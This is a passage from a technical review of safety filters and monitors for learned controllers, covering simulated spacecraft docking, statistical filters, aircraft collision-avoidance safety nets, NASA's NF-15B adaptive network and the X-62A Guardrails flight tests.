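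Hamilton and colleagues compared two types of filter, Simplex switching and minimal-change filtering based on barrier functions. Each type came in an explicit version, which uses a formula for the safe set, and an implicit version, which simulates the backup controller. In their main task, a 12 kg spacecraft starts at rest 100 to 150 metres from another and has to come within 20 metres of it at less than 0.2 m/s. The filter enforces a speed limit that falls as the spacecraft gets closer, from about 0.4 m/s at 100 metres to 0.24 m/s at 20 metres.

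The table shows how often controllers docked with the filter on and then off. All learned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm. Each figure is an average over ten controllers, with 100 attempts each.

| Task and filter | Trained with filter, no penalty | Trained with filter, penalty for interventions | Trained without filter, penalty for speeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D, explicit Simplex | 85% → 83% | 88% → 89% | 67% → 68% |
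| 2D, explicit barrier | 96% → 23% | 93% → 80% | 68% → 69% |
| 2D, implicit Simplex | 92% → 34% | 73% → 46% | 91% → 93% |
| 2D, implicit barrier | 96% → 19% | 95% → 77% | 78% → 76% |
| 3D, explicit Simplex | 60% → 55% | 94% → 93% | 90% → 89% |
| 3D, explicit barrier | 68% → 54% | 89% → 89% | 88% → 89% |
| 3D, implicit Simplex | 50% → 44% | 89% → 92% | 81% → 79% |
| 3D, implicit barrier | 3% → 0% | 3% → 0% | 3% → 80% |

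In three of the four 2D set-ups, controllers trained without a penalty mostly failed when the filter was turned off. Docking rates also understate how much the controllers depended on the filter. With explicit Simplex in 2D, the docking rate without the filter was 83%, but the controllers broke the speed limit in about 155 of the 230 steps of an average attempt.

Training with a filter only partly explains why controllers do worse when the filter is off, because controllers trained with neither a filter nor a penalty also did much worse without one. In the 2D implicit Simplex set-up, these controllers docked in 73% of attempts with the filter on and 27% with it off. Their reward included no incentive to obey the speed limit, and adding a filter during training did not create one.

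A penalty for each intervention removed the drop in docking rates with the three working 3D filters, but a clear drop remained in three of the four 2D set-ups. The penalty was only 0.001 for each step with an intervention, so 200 such steps added up to 0.2, compared with a reward of 1 for docking. Controllers trained without a filter lost at least 0.1 for each step over the speed limit. Hamilton and colleagues leave open whether a larger penalty for interventions would have prevented the dependence.

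Small differences between rows mean little. The controllers in the last column were trained without a filter, so its four 2D rows should describe the same experiment, but success without a filter ranges from 68% to 93%. Comparisons within a cell are more reliable because they use the same controllers.

The other tasks and algorithms provide less evidence about dependence on the filter. Balancing a pendulum was so easy that PPO controllers trained with a filter, with or without a penalty, never needed the filter afterwards. With soft actor-critic (SAC), another learning algorithm, docking succeeded in at most 11% of attempts regardless of the filter, probably in part because the reward values had been chosen for PPO, so these docking results cannot show whether SAC controllers become dependent.

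*The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) states the study's finding more strongly than the original did. It says that controllers will become dependent unless the reward reinforces safe behaviour, for example by penalising interventions. The original study found that controllers sometimes become dependent, and the table shows that a penalty may not be enough to prevent this.

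*Learning When to Act* (2026) reports that a filter and its penalty together improved a learned controller. The controller chooses a command and how long to wait before sending the next one, and longer waits reduce communication. Disabling the filter and penalty shortened the average wait from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds on a pendulum, from 0.308 to 0.167 on a cart balancing a pole, and from 0.281 to 0.222 on a quadrotor drone. The cart-pole and the quadrotor also strayed further from their targets. The experiment did not test the filter and penalty separately, so their individual effects are unknown.

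In the same paper, the filter intervened in 80.6% of steps when the pendulum controller could choose only its commands and not the waiting time, an extreme case of reliance on a filter. The system then behaved like a conventional linear controller, so the neural network contributed little.

A controller that depends on the filter to stay within the limit will break the limit as soon as the filter fails. This dependence removes a layer of protection, but it may be acceptable if the filter always stays on.

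### What the filters cost

The last column of the table also gives the clearest measure of how much a filter itself impairs performance, because those controllers had learned to obey the speed limit without one. Switching a filter on changed their docking rate by less than three percentage points in seven of the eight set-ups.

Simplex intervened in about one step per attempt or fewer, while the explicit and implicit barrier filters in 2D, which act earlier, made corrections in about 135 to 140 of 750 to 800 steps. Attempts with the three working barrier filters took 2% to 3% more steps on average.

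In the eighth set-up, the implicit barrier filter in 3D, the filter intervened at every step and success fell from 80% to 3%. Under the filter, controllers trained in three different ways had the same average reward, duration and success rate to the last printed digit, which suggests that the filter's output no longer depended on their commands. This looks more like an implementation fault than the performance loss normally expected from a minimal-change filter.

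A filter can also improve performance. In 2D, controllers trained with a barrier filter and a penalty docked in 93% to 95% of attempts with the filter on, taking about 500 to 510 steps per attempt on average. The corresponding controllers trained and flown without a filter docked in 69% to 76% of attempts and took about 730 to 770 steps. This is probably because a controller can fly close to the speed limit if the filter prevents it from going over. The filter-trained controllers were among those that did worse and broke the limit with the filter off, so their better performance depended on the filter.

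Docking may suit filters, because a spacecraft that slows down can still dock. In Kim and colleagues' corridor task, by contrast, retreating to the side pocket kept the robot from its goal. How much a filter hurts task performance therefore depends on whether the backup's actions also help complete the task.

### Retraining from overridden commands

Every intervention identifies a state in which the controller chose badly, so engineers can use interventions as training data. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) introduced this idea. When the neural controller proposes a command that would lead to a state from which the backup could not recover, the backup takes over, and an adaptation module adds the rejected command, with a penalty, to a pool of training examples. While the backup is in control, the module can also record the commands the neural controller would have issued. The system later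 returns control to the retrained network.

*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) describes two ways to build the training examples. Suppose the delivery robot proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s² and the filter brakes at 5 m/s² instead. In off-policy retraining, the example records the braking command and what happened next. In shadow-mode retraining, the module simulates one step of the rejected acceleration and records the predicted result. The network learns directly that accelerating was a mistake, but the simulation requires a model of the robot. Off-policy retraining is the paper's preferred method because it takes less computation and needs no model.

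The paper also reports that the controller changed more steadily when the module kept the original training examples and replaced them gradually. Keeping these examples allowed retraining to start almost at once. A batch of only emergencies would be small and would show the network little of its normal task.

Hamilton and colleagues found that controllers' performance depended on the choice of algorithm. In one set-up, they replaced each overridden command in the training data with the command the filter had sent. PPO controllers trained this way never docked without the filter and docked in at most 3% of attempts with it. On the pendulum task, PPO controllers failed after an average of 65 of 200 steps when the filter was off. SAC controllers trained on the same kind of data kept the pendulum up for all 200 steps.

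PPO is an on-policy algorithm, designed to learn from data generated by the controller it is improving, and the filter's commands don't come from that controller. Off-policy algorithms such as SAC can learn from another controller's commands, and the 2022 retraining method also uses an off-policy algorithm. Hamilton and colleagues instead say that PPO failed because frequent interventions near the limit kept the controllers from exploring alternatives. Both explanations may be correct.

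These experiments also trained new controllers from scratch, whereas Neural Simplex corrects a controller that already works. The PPO failures show that copying the filter's commands into the training data can make a controller worse, but not that retraining a working controller would fail.

### Filters with statistical guarantees

When the recoverable set is too hard to calculate, researchers can train a neural network to estimate how much safety margin a backup will keep. The network may overestimate this margin. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, uses past errors to correct such estimates.

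Suppose a network predicts how many metres the delivery robot will have left after an emergency stop. Engineers make 99 test stops that they did not use in training and record how much each prediction was too high, or zero if it was not. If the 95th smallest error is 0.8 metres, the robot subtracts 0.8 metres from every future prediction. If the next stop comes from the same mix of conditions as the test stops, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The chance that the robot has at least the corrected distance left is therefore 95% or more, regardless of how the network works.

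The guarantee requires the test stops and the new stop to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. If all the test stops were on dry pavement and the new one is on wet pavement, they are not exchangeable and the 95% no longer applies. Even when the stops are exchangeable, the 95% is an average. If 5% of stops happen on ice, the corrected prediction could be too high for every stop on ice and the guarantee would still hold. The guarantee also covers only one prediction, not a whole journey with hundreds of them.

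In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) applied the method to a simulated car that had to overtake one vehicle and avoid an oncoming one. The main controller was a simple hand-written program that ignored both vehicles. The filter contained the learned parts, which were five networks that estimated the safety margin, each with its own learned backup controller. Tabbara and colleagues calibrated each network on 10,000 states. The filter switched to the backup when the corrected margin for the next state was zero or less.

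Each version went through 50 trials, with a permitted error of 6% in the calibration. A collision or leaving the road counted as a violation.

| Controller | Trials with a violation |
|---|---|
| Main controller alone | 46% |
| Single filters 1 to 5 | 8%, 22%, 2%, 4%, 6% |
| All five filters, choosing the safest at each step | 4% |
| All five filters, keeping the first choice until the danger passes | 6% |

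Every filter reduced violations, although the main controller ignored traffic and was therefore easy to improve. Every trial without a violation ended with a completed overtaking manoeuvre, so the filters did not leave the car stuck. The paper's text describes the combination of five filters as matching the best single filter, but the combination had two violations and the best filter had one, a difference that could easily be chance with 50 trials. More clearly in the combination's favour, it worked well even though it included the filter with 11 violations.

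More caution did not always make the car safer. Filter 2, which needed the largest correction to its estimates and so switched to its backup earliest, had the most violations. Tabbara and colleagues suggest that early switching put the backup in situations it had rarely met in training, where it behaved unpredictably. Contrary to their expectations, violations also did not fall steadily as they made the calibration stricter.

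Changing the switching threshold also undermines the calibration. Tabbara and colleagues collected their calibration data with uncorrected estimates. The corrected filter switches at different moments, so the car visits different states and exchangeability may fail, as they acknowledge. They therefore add a second stage that tests the finished system on complete journeys. If *k* of *N* journeys end in a violation, the chance that a new journey is safe is at least

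(*N* − *k*)/(*N* + 1).

This probability is an average over possible sets of test journeys as well as over the new journey. For the combination with two violations in 50 trials, the formula gives 48/51, or about 94%. For this particular set of trials, the same theory gives 95% confidence only that fewer than about 12% of journeys would end in a violation. Both figures apply only to journeys whose starting conditions come from the same distribution as the tests, so engineers have to test again if oncoming cars drive faster than in the simulation.

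### Safety nets for collision-avoidance networks

When a network has a finite list of possible inputs, engineers can check its output for each one. ACAS X, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance systems, chooses its advice from tables that need at least 4 GiB of memory, more than current aircraft computers have. A neural network can store an approximation of such a table in much less space, but it gets some entries wrong. A safety net is a second, smaller table of the correct answers for those entries. The system checks this table first and uses the network only if the table has no entry for the input.

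In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) built safety nets for HCAS and VCAS, simplified open-source systems that advise pilots to turn or to change their climb rate. They varied the size and design of the networks and trained each version five times. They trained and tested the networks on every table entry, because the aim was to memorise the table. There are no other inputs to generalise to, so the usual objection to testing on training data does not apply.

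| | HCAS (turning) | VCAS (climbing and descending) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Table entries in total | about 2.2 million | about 36.5 million |
| Entries the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks and safety net | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Average time per answer on a desktop processor | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

The safety net makes the answers correct for 100% of the entries, including about 800,000 for which the VCAS networks alone would give the wrong advice. The answers also arrive in far less than the roughly one second that the system's cycle allows.

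The 100% figure applies only at the grid points of the table. In flight, the system rounds the aircraft's situation to the nearest grid point. HCAS divides the full circle of directions into 41 values, 9 degrees apart if evenly spaced. Rounding can therefore change the direction by up to 4.5 degrees, enough to misplace an aircraft 30,000 feet away by about 2,400 feet. The original systems interpolate between grid points instead. An earlier safety-net study proved agreement over continuous regions, but only for fixed speeds and one value of the time to closest approach.

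The comparison is between individual pieces of advice, not complete encounters, so it gives no collision rate. It also treats the original table as correct. If the table gives bad advice in some situation, the safety net will reproduce it.

Christensen and colleagues compare their systems with the 4 GiB needed for ACAS X, which exaggerates the memory savings because HCAS and VCAS are much smaller problems. A plain table that stores only the best advice for each grid point, at one byte per entry, would need about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, less than the safety-net versions. They estimate that a more compact storage format would reduce the safety-net version of VCAS to about 20 MiB. The method would be more useful for full-size systems, but they warn that their results cannot be used to predict how large a safety net those would need.

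### What simulation cannot show

In many of these experiments, the filter and the simulator use the same equations. The pendulum filter of Hamilton and colleagues tests each command on a copy of the pendulum it controls. The highway filter predicts the car's next state with the same function that moves the simulated car. Both filters receive the true state instead of noisy measurements. These experiments test how the controller and the filter work together, but they test the filter only where its assumptions hold.

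The delivery robot hit the wall because its brakes were weaker than its Simplex filter was designed for. A simulator with the same incorrect braking strength would have shown a safe stop in all of a million runs. Running more simulations reduces the statistical error but does not correct an error in the model.

Researchers can simulate weaker brakes than the filter is designed for, or add noise and delays, but this tests only the errors they have thought of. Hamilton and colleagues leave noise and the transfer to real robots for future work.

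Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, compared simulation with flight. They trained a neural network to point a sensor on a small satellite at a target while keeping it at least 45 degrees from the Sun. Before the flight, they ran thousands of simple simulations, ten tests with the flight processor connected to a simulator, and eight that also included the satellite's control hardware. The processor tests showed that commands were coming too often for the satellite to settle between manoeuvres, and that there was an error in the calculation of those commands.

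In orbit, the satellite kept its sensor away from the Sun. When the team reran the simulations with the flight's actual starting conditions, the simulated attitude was mostly within 5 degrees of the flight data. The largest differences occurred as the satellite settled after large turns. The team could not have made the same comparison before launch because nobody knew the starting conditions precisely enough. They conclude that ground tests show trends and likely bounds, not exact behaviour.

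A monitor trained on simulation data also worked in this flight. The performance it predicted for the network began to fall after about 900 seconds, about 350 seconds before the sensor moved more than 30 degrees from its target. This was only one event, and the controller had not failed but had turned away from the target to avoid the Sun.

A satellite's rotation is relatively easy to model because there is no road surface, traffic or weather, so the close match may not carry over to cars or walking robots. The match is also little evidence of how well the safety filter works, which Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues leave to a later paper.

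## Flight tests on the F-15 and the X-62A

A fighter aircraft can overload its structure within seconds, whereas a satellite turns slowly enough that there is usually time to correct a bad pointing command. The fighter also flies through turbulent air, and its pilot reacts to whatever the software does. NASA's F-15 programme used output constraints, learning restrictions and automatic safing as safeguards for a neural network that learned in flight. The US Air Force's X-62A, a modified F-16, has flown with a safety filter supervising a human pilot and, in other tests, with AI at the controls.

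### The learning network on NASA's F-15

NASA's test aircraft, the NF-15B, was a heavily modified early F-15 with canards, an extra pair of small control surfaces ahead of the wing. NASA wanted a control system that would keep a damaged aircraft flyable. A reference model calculated how a healthy aircraft would respond to the pilot's stick. Conventional software then moved the control surfaces to match that response, and the network added corrections in roll, pitch and yaw. Its weights changed by the update law given earlier. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) dates this version's flights to early 2006.

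The NF-15B had no mechanical link between the stick and the control surfaces, so the pilot depended on the flight computers. These had four redundant channels, but the network ran on a single research processor. Larson and colleagues explain that this simplified the hardware and software but added risk, because the processor had no backup. The slides *F-15 IFCS*, by the project's chief engineer, Bosworth, describe a matching division in the software. The network was Class B software, which a tool generated from engineers' block diagrams. The control laws were in the stricter Class A and ran on all four channels. The flight computers also ran the safety monitors, so a fault in the research processor could not disable them.

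Engineers set the dead zones on the network's learning signals by flying moderately aggressive manoeuvres in a simulator, with the aircraft undamaged, recording the errors, and adding 20%.

An envelope monitor compared the aircraft's motion with fixed limits. If the aircraft exceeded any of them, the flight computers disconnected the network and returned to the conventional control laws. The pilot could choose between two sets of limits:

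| Quantity | Narrow envelope | Wide envelope |
|---|---|---|
| Normal acceleration | −1 to 2.1 g | −2 to 5 g |
| Lateral acceleration | ±0.5 g | ±1 g |
| Pitch rate | ±45° per second | ±60° per second |
| Roll rate | ±75° per second | ±300° per second |
| Angle of attack | −4° to 12° | −4° to 12° |
| Altitude | 15,000 to 35,000 feet | 15,000 to 35,000 feet |

Conventional control was a good safe state partly because the damage was simulated. *Addressing Control Research Issues Leading to Piloted Simulations* (Napolitano, Perhinschi and colleagues, 2004) describes an early simulator version of the safety monitor in which returning to conventional control also removed the simulated failure, so the pilot got an undamaged aircraft back. On an aircraft with real damage, disconnecting the network would leave the pilot to fly the damaged aircraft without the network's help.

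### Why the envelope monitor was too late

The team worried most about a hardover, a failure that produces a sudden extreme command that stays in one direction. The pilots required that disconnecting the network never add more than 2 g of normal acceleration or 0.5 g of lateral acceleration to steady flight.

The envelope monitor could not meet this requirement. In the simulated pitch-up hardover described earlier, it disconnected the network at 6 g, but the aircraft still peaked at about 10.5 g. (The table of limits in the same NASA report gives 5 g for the wide envelope.) In a simulated roll hardover, the team found the lateral acceleration unacceptable, but it never reached the monitor's limit, so the monitor did not trip. Acceleration builds up only after the control surfaces have moved and the aircraft has begun to rotate, so most of the available time has passed before a monitor that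 relies on it detects anything.

### The floating limiter

Engineers therefore added a floating limiter, which acts on the network's command before the aircraft responds. It works as follows:

1. The limiter places a window around each of the network's three commands. Inside the window, the command may change as fast as the actuators allow.
2. The window follows the command, but only at a slow drift rate.
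3. If the command keeps moving in one direction, it reaches the edge of the window. The limiter then holds it at the edge, so the command can change only as fast as the window drifts.
4. At the same moment, the limiter signals the network to stop learning and starts a persistence counter.
5. If the counter reaches its limit, the flight computers disconnect the network and return to conventional control.

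Napolitano and colleagues give formulas for the window in their simulator version. For a command *s*, a window size *D*, a drift rate *R* and a time step Δ*t*, the upper and lower edges at step *n* are

*U*ₙ = min(*s*ₙ + *D*, *U*ₙ₋₁ + *R*Δ*t*) and *L*ₙ = max(*s*ₙ − *D*, *L*ₙ₋₁ − *R*Δ*t*).

The counter prevents many nuisance activations because it returns to zero if the command moves back inside the window in time. In one simulation, the network's roll command crossed the edge of the window at 15.275 seconds and the monitor tripped at 15.4 seconds. The limiter held the command at the edge for the 0.125 seconds in between.

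Larson and colleagues list the constants for the flight version. The network's commands are angular accelerations, so the window is measured in degrees per second squared and its drift in degrees per second cubed.

| Setting | Roll | Pitch | Yaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window size | 200 | 52 | 0.10 |
| Drift before any failure | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.01 |
| Drift during transition, tail surface frozen at trim | 150 | 50 | 0.03 |
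| Drift after transition, same failure | 500 | 90 | 0.01 |
| Absolute limit on the command | 775 | 300 | 0.2 |
| Persistence time (seconds) | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Suppose a fault makes the network jump from commanding no pitch correction to commanding the maximum. If the window extends 52 degrees per second squared on each side, as in the formulas, the limiter lets through 52 immediately and 52.1 a tenth of a second later, when it disconnects the network. An aircraft that followed this command exactly would change its pitch rate by only about 5 degrees per second in that time.

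The same settings would be too tight when the network has to correct for a failure. In three seconds, a drift of 1 degree per second cubed moves the window by only 3 degrees per second squared, while the transition setting moves it by 150. The limiter therefore starts tight, loosens for three seconds after a simulated failure, and then changes to a third setting. Engineers could choose separate drift rates for each type and size of failure because they had introduced the failures themselves. In service, the aircraft would first have to detect and identify the damage, and a mistake could leave the limiter too tight or too loose.

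A floating window also cannot stop a command that grows slowly, because the window moves with the command. At the final pitch setting, a faulty command could rise by just under 90 degrees per second squared each second without reaching the window's edge. It would reach the absolute limit of 300 degrees per second squared after about 3.3 seconds. Until then, the aircraft would depend on the conventional feedback, the envelope monitor and the pilot. The absolute limit is also the only part of the limiter that would stop slow parameter drift.

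Because the network responds to the pilot's inputs, the limiter also prevented the pilot from pulling the stick back faster than the window drifted. Larson and colleagues considered this a reasonable compromise, since it still allowed normal manoeuvres such as wind-up turns, in which the aircraft turns ever more tightly.

Napolitano and colleagues first considered 36 signals for the monitor, covering tracking errors, weights, network outputs and how fast each changed. They found that none was redundant. In one simulated failure, a check on the network's output detected the problem and a check on the sum of its weights missed it, while in another the opposite happened. They still reduced the list to six signals to make the monitor easier to validate. Monitoring fewer signals can delay detection. Tighter settings can recover the lost time, but they cause more false alarms.

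### Hardovers and premature disengagements in simulation

Larson and colleagues tested the floating limiter in batches of simulated manoeuvres, including rolls, 4 g turns and 3 g roll reversals. They ran each manoeuvre repeatedly, inserting a hardover half a second later each time, so a 20-second manoeuvre gave 40 runs. They would fly a test condition only if the load on the airframe stayed within 80% of its design limit. The remaining 20% allowed for errors in the loads model and uncertainty about the network.

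| Simulated hardover | Peak normal acceleration without the floating limiter | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch hardover, envelope monitor active | 10.5 g | 2.3 g |
| After a canard failure | 11 g | 2.5 g |
| With the left tail surface frozen at trim | 8.5 g | 2.5 g |

An aircraft in level flight already experiences 1 g, so a peak of 2.5 g adds 1.5 g and meets the pilots' requirement. The limiter kept calculated loads on the forward fuselage well below 80% of the design limit. Without it, they exceeded 200% after the canard failure and 150% with the frozen tail surface.

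In a few simulated cases, the limiter disconnected the network too early, either within a few time steps of engagement or during the manoeuvre. This happened with the most severe failures, usually because the pitch command reached the edge of its window. Engineers avoided the problem by replacing the scripted stick movements with recordings of a pilot flying the simulator. The pilot had compensated for the aircraft's reduced stability, which the script could not do. The early disconnections therefore came partly from the test method, but they also show that the limiter left little room between a hardover and a large, legitimate correction.

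All these figures depend on the simulator. To check it, Larson and colleagues replayed the pilot's inputs from a flight in which the left tail surface froze after 7.5 seconds. The simulated motion matched the flight closely, except for the network's very small yaw signal. The match was worse in other tests. According to Bosworth's slides, a failure meant to destabilise the aircraft had less effect in flight than the aerodynamic model predicted, so the error happened to be on the safe side.

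### Flights with a frozen tail surface

The F-15's stabilators, the movable surfaces of its tail, provide most of its pitch and roll control. To simulate a jam, the flight computers held the left stabilator at its angle for steady flight, or 2 or 4 degrees away from it. Moving the stick forward or backward then produced more roll than pitch.

Two pilots flew in close formation with another aircraft and rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, on which 1 is best and 10 is worst. Ratings below 4 correspond to the best of the scale's handling levels. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes report these ratings for holding a precise position:

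| Stabilator angle from trim | Pilot A, network off | Pilot A, network on | Pilot B, network off | Pilot B, network on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| −2° | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| −4° | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

Without a failure, both pilots gave a rating of 2. The network brought no consistent improvement. The pilots were also learning, which weakens the comparison. Pilot A rated the same failure 5 on the first attempt and 3 on a later date, both times with the network off. With practice, the pilots began to move the stick diagonally without noticing, which cancelled much of the unwanted roll. The failures were therefore milder than the team had expected and left little for the network to improve.

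The diagonal movements may also have affected the network's learning, because they made pitch and roll vary together. The network can learn to separate the effects of two inputs only if the inputs vary independently.

Pilot B's ratings of 7 came from a pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections are out of step with the aircraft's motion and amplify it. To find the cause, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes put the network's final weights into a linear model of the aircraft. The largest contribution came from a weight that fed a roll signal into the pitch correction. Setting it to zero in the model made the roll response more normal but brought back some of the unwanted pitch that the weight had suppressed.

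A second weight, in the roll network, could have solved the problem without this drawback. It stood at −0.15 in the flight that Bosworth and Williams-Hayes analysed. When they set it to its limit of −0.50 in the model, the roll response returned to what the designers wanted. The network never made this change because its dead zone removed every error that would have driven the weight, even during the oscillation. They recommend a smaller dead zone but warn that the network must not become too sensitive. Their explanation rests on a model with fixed weights, so a flight with the smaller dead zone would still have to confirm it.

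A weight limit may also have held back the pitch correction, since one pitch weight reached its limit during formation flying. The network still reduced the unwanted roll by about 30% at around half a cycle per second in Pilot A's flight with the stabilator at −2 degrees. The aircraft also responded faster in pitch, and the pilot described it as less sluggish.

The oscillation also shows a gap in the safeguards, because neither the floating limiter nor the envelope monitor is designed to detect a moderate oscillation that makes the aircraft hard to fly. The limiter is built to pass commands that reverse direction within its window, and the monitor acts only when the motion becomes large.

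### Flights with a less stable aircraft

In another series of flights, NASA applied a multiplier to the canards' response to the angle of attack, the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. A multiplier of 1 left the aircraft unchanged, and more negative values made it less stable. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* describes flights with multipliers down to −1.75 without the network and −1.5 with it.

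The table gives two measures of how far the control system was from instability. The gain margin, in decibels, is how much the control loop could weaken before the aircraft became unstable. The phase margin, in degrees of a cycle, is how much lag could be added to the loop before the aircraft became unstable.

| Canard multiplier | Gain margin, network off → on | Phase margin, network off → on |
|---|---|---|
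| −0.5 | −5.3 → −6.3 dB | 47° → 47° |
| −1.0 | −3.1 → −6.5 dB | 41° → 47° |
| −1.25 | −2.5 → −4.6 dB | 28° → 41° |
| −1.5 | −1.7 → −5.0 dB | 17° → 46° |

The clearest benefit in the F-15 flights came in the most severe case measured both with and without the network. The network raised the loss of loop strength that would have made the aircraft unstable from 18% to 44%.

However, Bosworth calculated the margins for a network that had stopped learning. He combined flight measurements with a model of the controller in which he fixed each weight at its average during the test. In flight, the weights kept changing, especially after the larger failures. Each test ended with a frequency sweep, in which the pilot moved the stick back and forth faster and faster. When the pilot repeated the sweep at −1.5 without resetting the network, the weights changed again and one of them reached its limit.

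After the second sweep, the aircraft followed the reference model more closely, but a resonance began to appear at about 2.4 cycles per second. The network had strengthened the control loop, which reduces the stability margin at high frequencies and could eventually make the airframe vibrate. The learning rule is designed only to reduce tracking errors and does not measure stability. Bosworth suggests including the measured margin in the learning rule, or letting the reference model adapt so that the aircraft can follow it with less effort.

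Some of the errors were also impossible to correct, because during the fast part of the sweep the pilot demanded motions that no F-15 could follow. The network adjusted its weights as if the aircraft were damaged. Pilots do not make such sweeps in normal flying, but Bosworth notes that gusts or abrupt manoeuvres to avoid a collision may have a similar effect. A learning restriction could stop updates when the command exceeds what a healthy aircraft can do.

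According to Bosworth's slides, turbulence and measurement noise did not harm the learning, and the only safety disengagements in flight followed very aggressive pilot inputs. Bosworth does not report how many there were. If no disengagement came from a network fault, the floating limiter never had to stop a real hardover. The evidence that it can stop one comes only from simulation, though the flight tests did provide evidence that it did not constantly interrupt normal flying.

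### Guardrails on the X-62A

Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails, the blended filter described earlier, in conditions designed to trigger it. Guardrails is an output constraint that gives a backup manoeuvre more influence as the aircraft approaches a limit. They ran the trials with the US Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base between 9 and 20 September 2024, completing 14 test points in five flights, and published the results in 2026. They believe that no one had flown a filter based on control barrier functions on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft before.

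The paper presents Guardrails as a supervisor for both people and AI, but a human pilot flew the aircraft in every test. Andrew Singletary, the paper's first author, is also chief executive of 3Laws, which develops this kind of safety technology for robots.

The backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn, to the left or right depending on which was shorter. Guardrails predicted it with a simple eight-variable model that treated the aircraft as a point and left out wind, angle of attack and changes in airspeed.

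| Limits | What the pilot did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Load factor from 0.2 to 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick | Overshoots by fractions of a g |
| Altitude from 18,700 to 22,700 feet | Pushed up against the ceiling, then down against the floor | Aircraft stayed within the limits but oscillated near the floor |
| Geofence (a vertical boundary in the air) | Flew straight at it, then tried to roll towards it for about 25 seconds | Aircraft turned and flew alongside the boundary |
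| Geofence and altitude floor | Descended towards both at once | Aircraft banked to about 60 degrees and pitched up |
| Geofence, altitude and load factor | Attacked the limits repeatedly, in one test for ten minutes | Position limits held, with slight load-factor overshoots |

Singletary and colleagues report a 100% success rate for completing test points, but the load factor still exceeded its limit several times because the actuators overshot the clamped command. A lower clamp would leave room for the overshoot. The filter could also use a more detailed actuator model to limit the measured load factor.

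Blending the pilot's commands with the backup's caused the oscillation. When the pilot pushed the nose down near the floor, the backup gained influence and raised the aircraft. As the margin grew, the pilot regained influence and pushed the aircraft down again. A stronger backup, or a blend that changed more sharply near the limit, would have reduced the oscillation but taken more authority from the pilot, which the team chose not to do. Designers supervising a neural network might choose differently, since they don't have to preserve a pilot's feeling of control.

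Guardrails was also more cautious than necessary near the altitude floor, intervening relatively far from the limit. In some tests, the aircraft lost speed rapidly. Guardrails did not control airspeed, so it could keep the aircraft above the floor and inside the geofence while the loss of speed became dangerous. Singletary and colleagues propose limits on pitch and angle of attack to prevent this. These limits could conflict with the altitude floor, because lowering the nose preserves speed but loses height.

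Some of these results carry over to an AI pilot better than others. The proof for the blended filter holds for commands from any source, and the flights tested the aircraft model, the backup turn and the blending under deliberately bad commands. A test pilot who keeps trying to cross a boundary may test these parts harder than a well-trained network would. But a network can reverse its command at every time step, while a person moves the stick fairly smoothly. A network may also have learned to rely on the filter, as the simulated docking controllers did. The September 2024 flights did not test such rapid reversals or a network that relies on the filter.

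### AI pilots on the X-62A

AI agents had already flown the X-62A in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16 in 2023, in tests run by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). According to DARPA's April 2024 announcement, safety pilots aboard the X-62A could disconnect the AI but did not have to during the dogfights.

The pilots' switch was probably not the only safeguard. Napolitano and colleagues list the F-16 VISTA, as the X-62A was then called, among test aircraft with a monitor that checks whether it is safe to switch to experimental control. Singletary and colleagues also mention "safety trips" that high loads can cause. DARPA's statement about the switch therefore does not show how often automatic limits changed the AI's commands or ended a run.

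In April 2026, the Test Pilot School ran two further programmes on the aircraft, HAVE HEAT and HAVE HOLIDAYS, which the Air Force announced on 4 August. In HAVE HEAT, AI agents used live data from an infrared sensor to steer the X-62A towards other aircraft. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. A photograph with the article shows the school's director of research and a squadron commander leaving for a HAVE HEAT mission. This suggests that people were aboard the X-62A, although the caption does not identify their aircraft or role.

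HAVE HOLIDAYS is more relevant to output constraints. *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (EIN Presswire, 2026), an Air Force release, lists tests of "enhanced safety rules" that keep autonomous vehicles within limits set by the user. The programme also installed an autonomous agent from an outside supplier. The release does not specify the rules, state whether they supervised that agent, or name Guardrails. It also does not report the number of interventions, their causes or how often a pilot took over.

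The announcements therefore show that AI agents controlled the aircraft and that the school tested some form of output constraint. Comparing these tests with Guardrails would require a record of what the AI commanded, what reached the aircraft and which safeguard caused the difference, and the announcements do not include one. An intercept that succeeded without any correction and one that succeeded only after the safety rules intervened twice would both count towards the 27.

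### Reading a small number of flights

Even a few flights can disprove an assumption. One formation flight showed that the F-15's dead zone could block a necessary correction, and one hard pull showed that the X-62A's load factor did not follow its command as smoothly as it did in the model. Both problems involved real actuators or a real pilot, which simulators often represent poorly. Test teams can find such problems at little risk by placing the limits far from any real danger. The Guardrails floor was thousands of feet above the ground, so the pilot could repeatedly try to break through it, and a breach would have meant only a failed test.

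Estimating a failure rate takes far more data. If 14 independent trials produce no breach of a position limit, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 19%. The tests in Guardrails support an even weaker claim, because some of the 14 test points tested only the load factor, and all of them used the same aircraft at conditions the team had chosen. The F-15's four redundant channels address faults too rare to be expected in a test series of this size.

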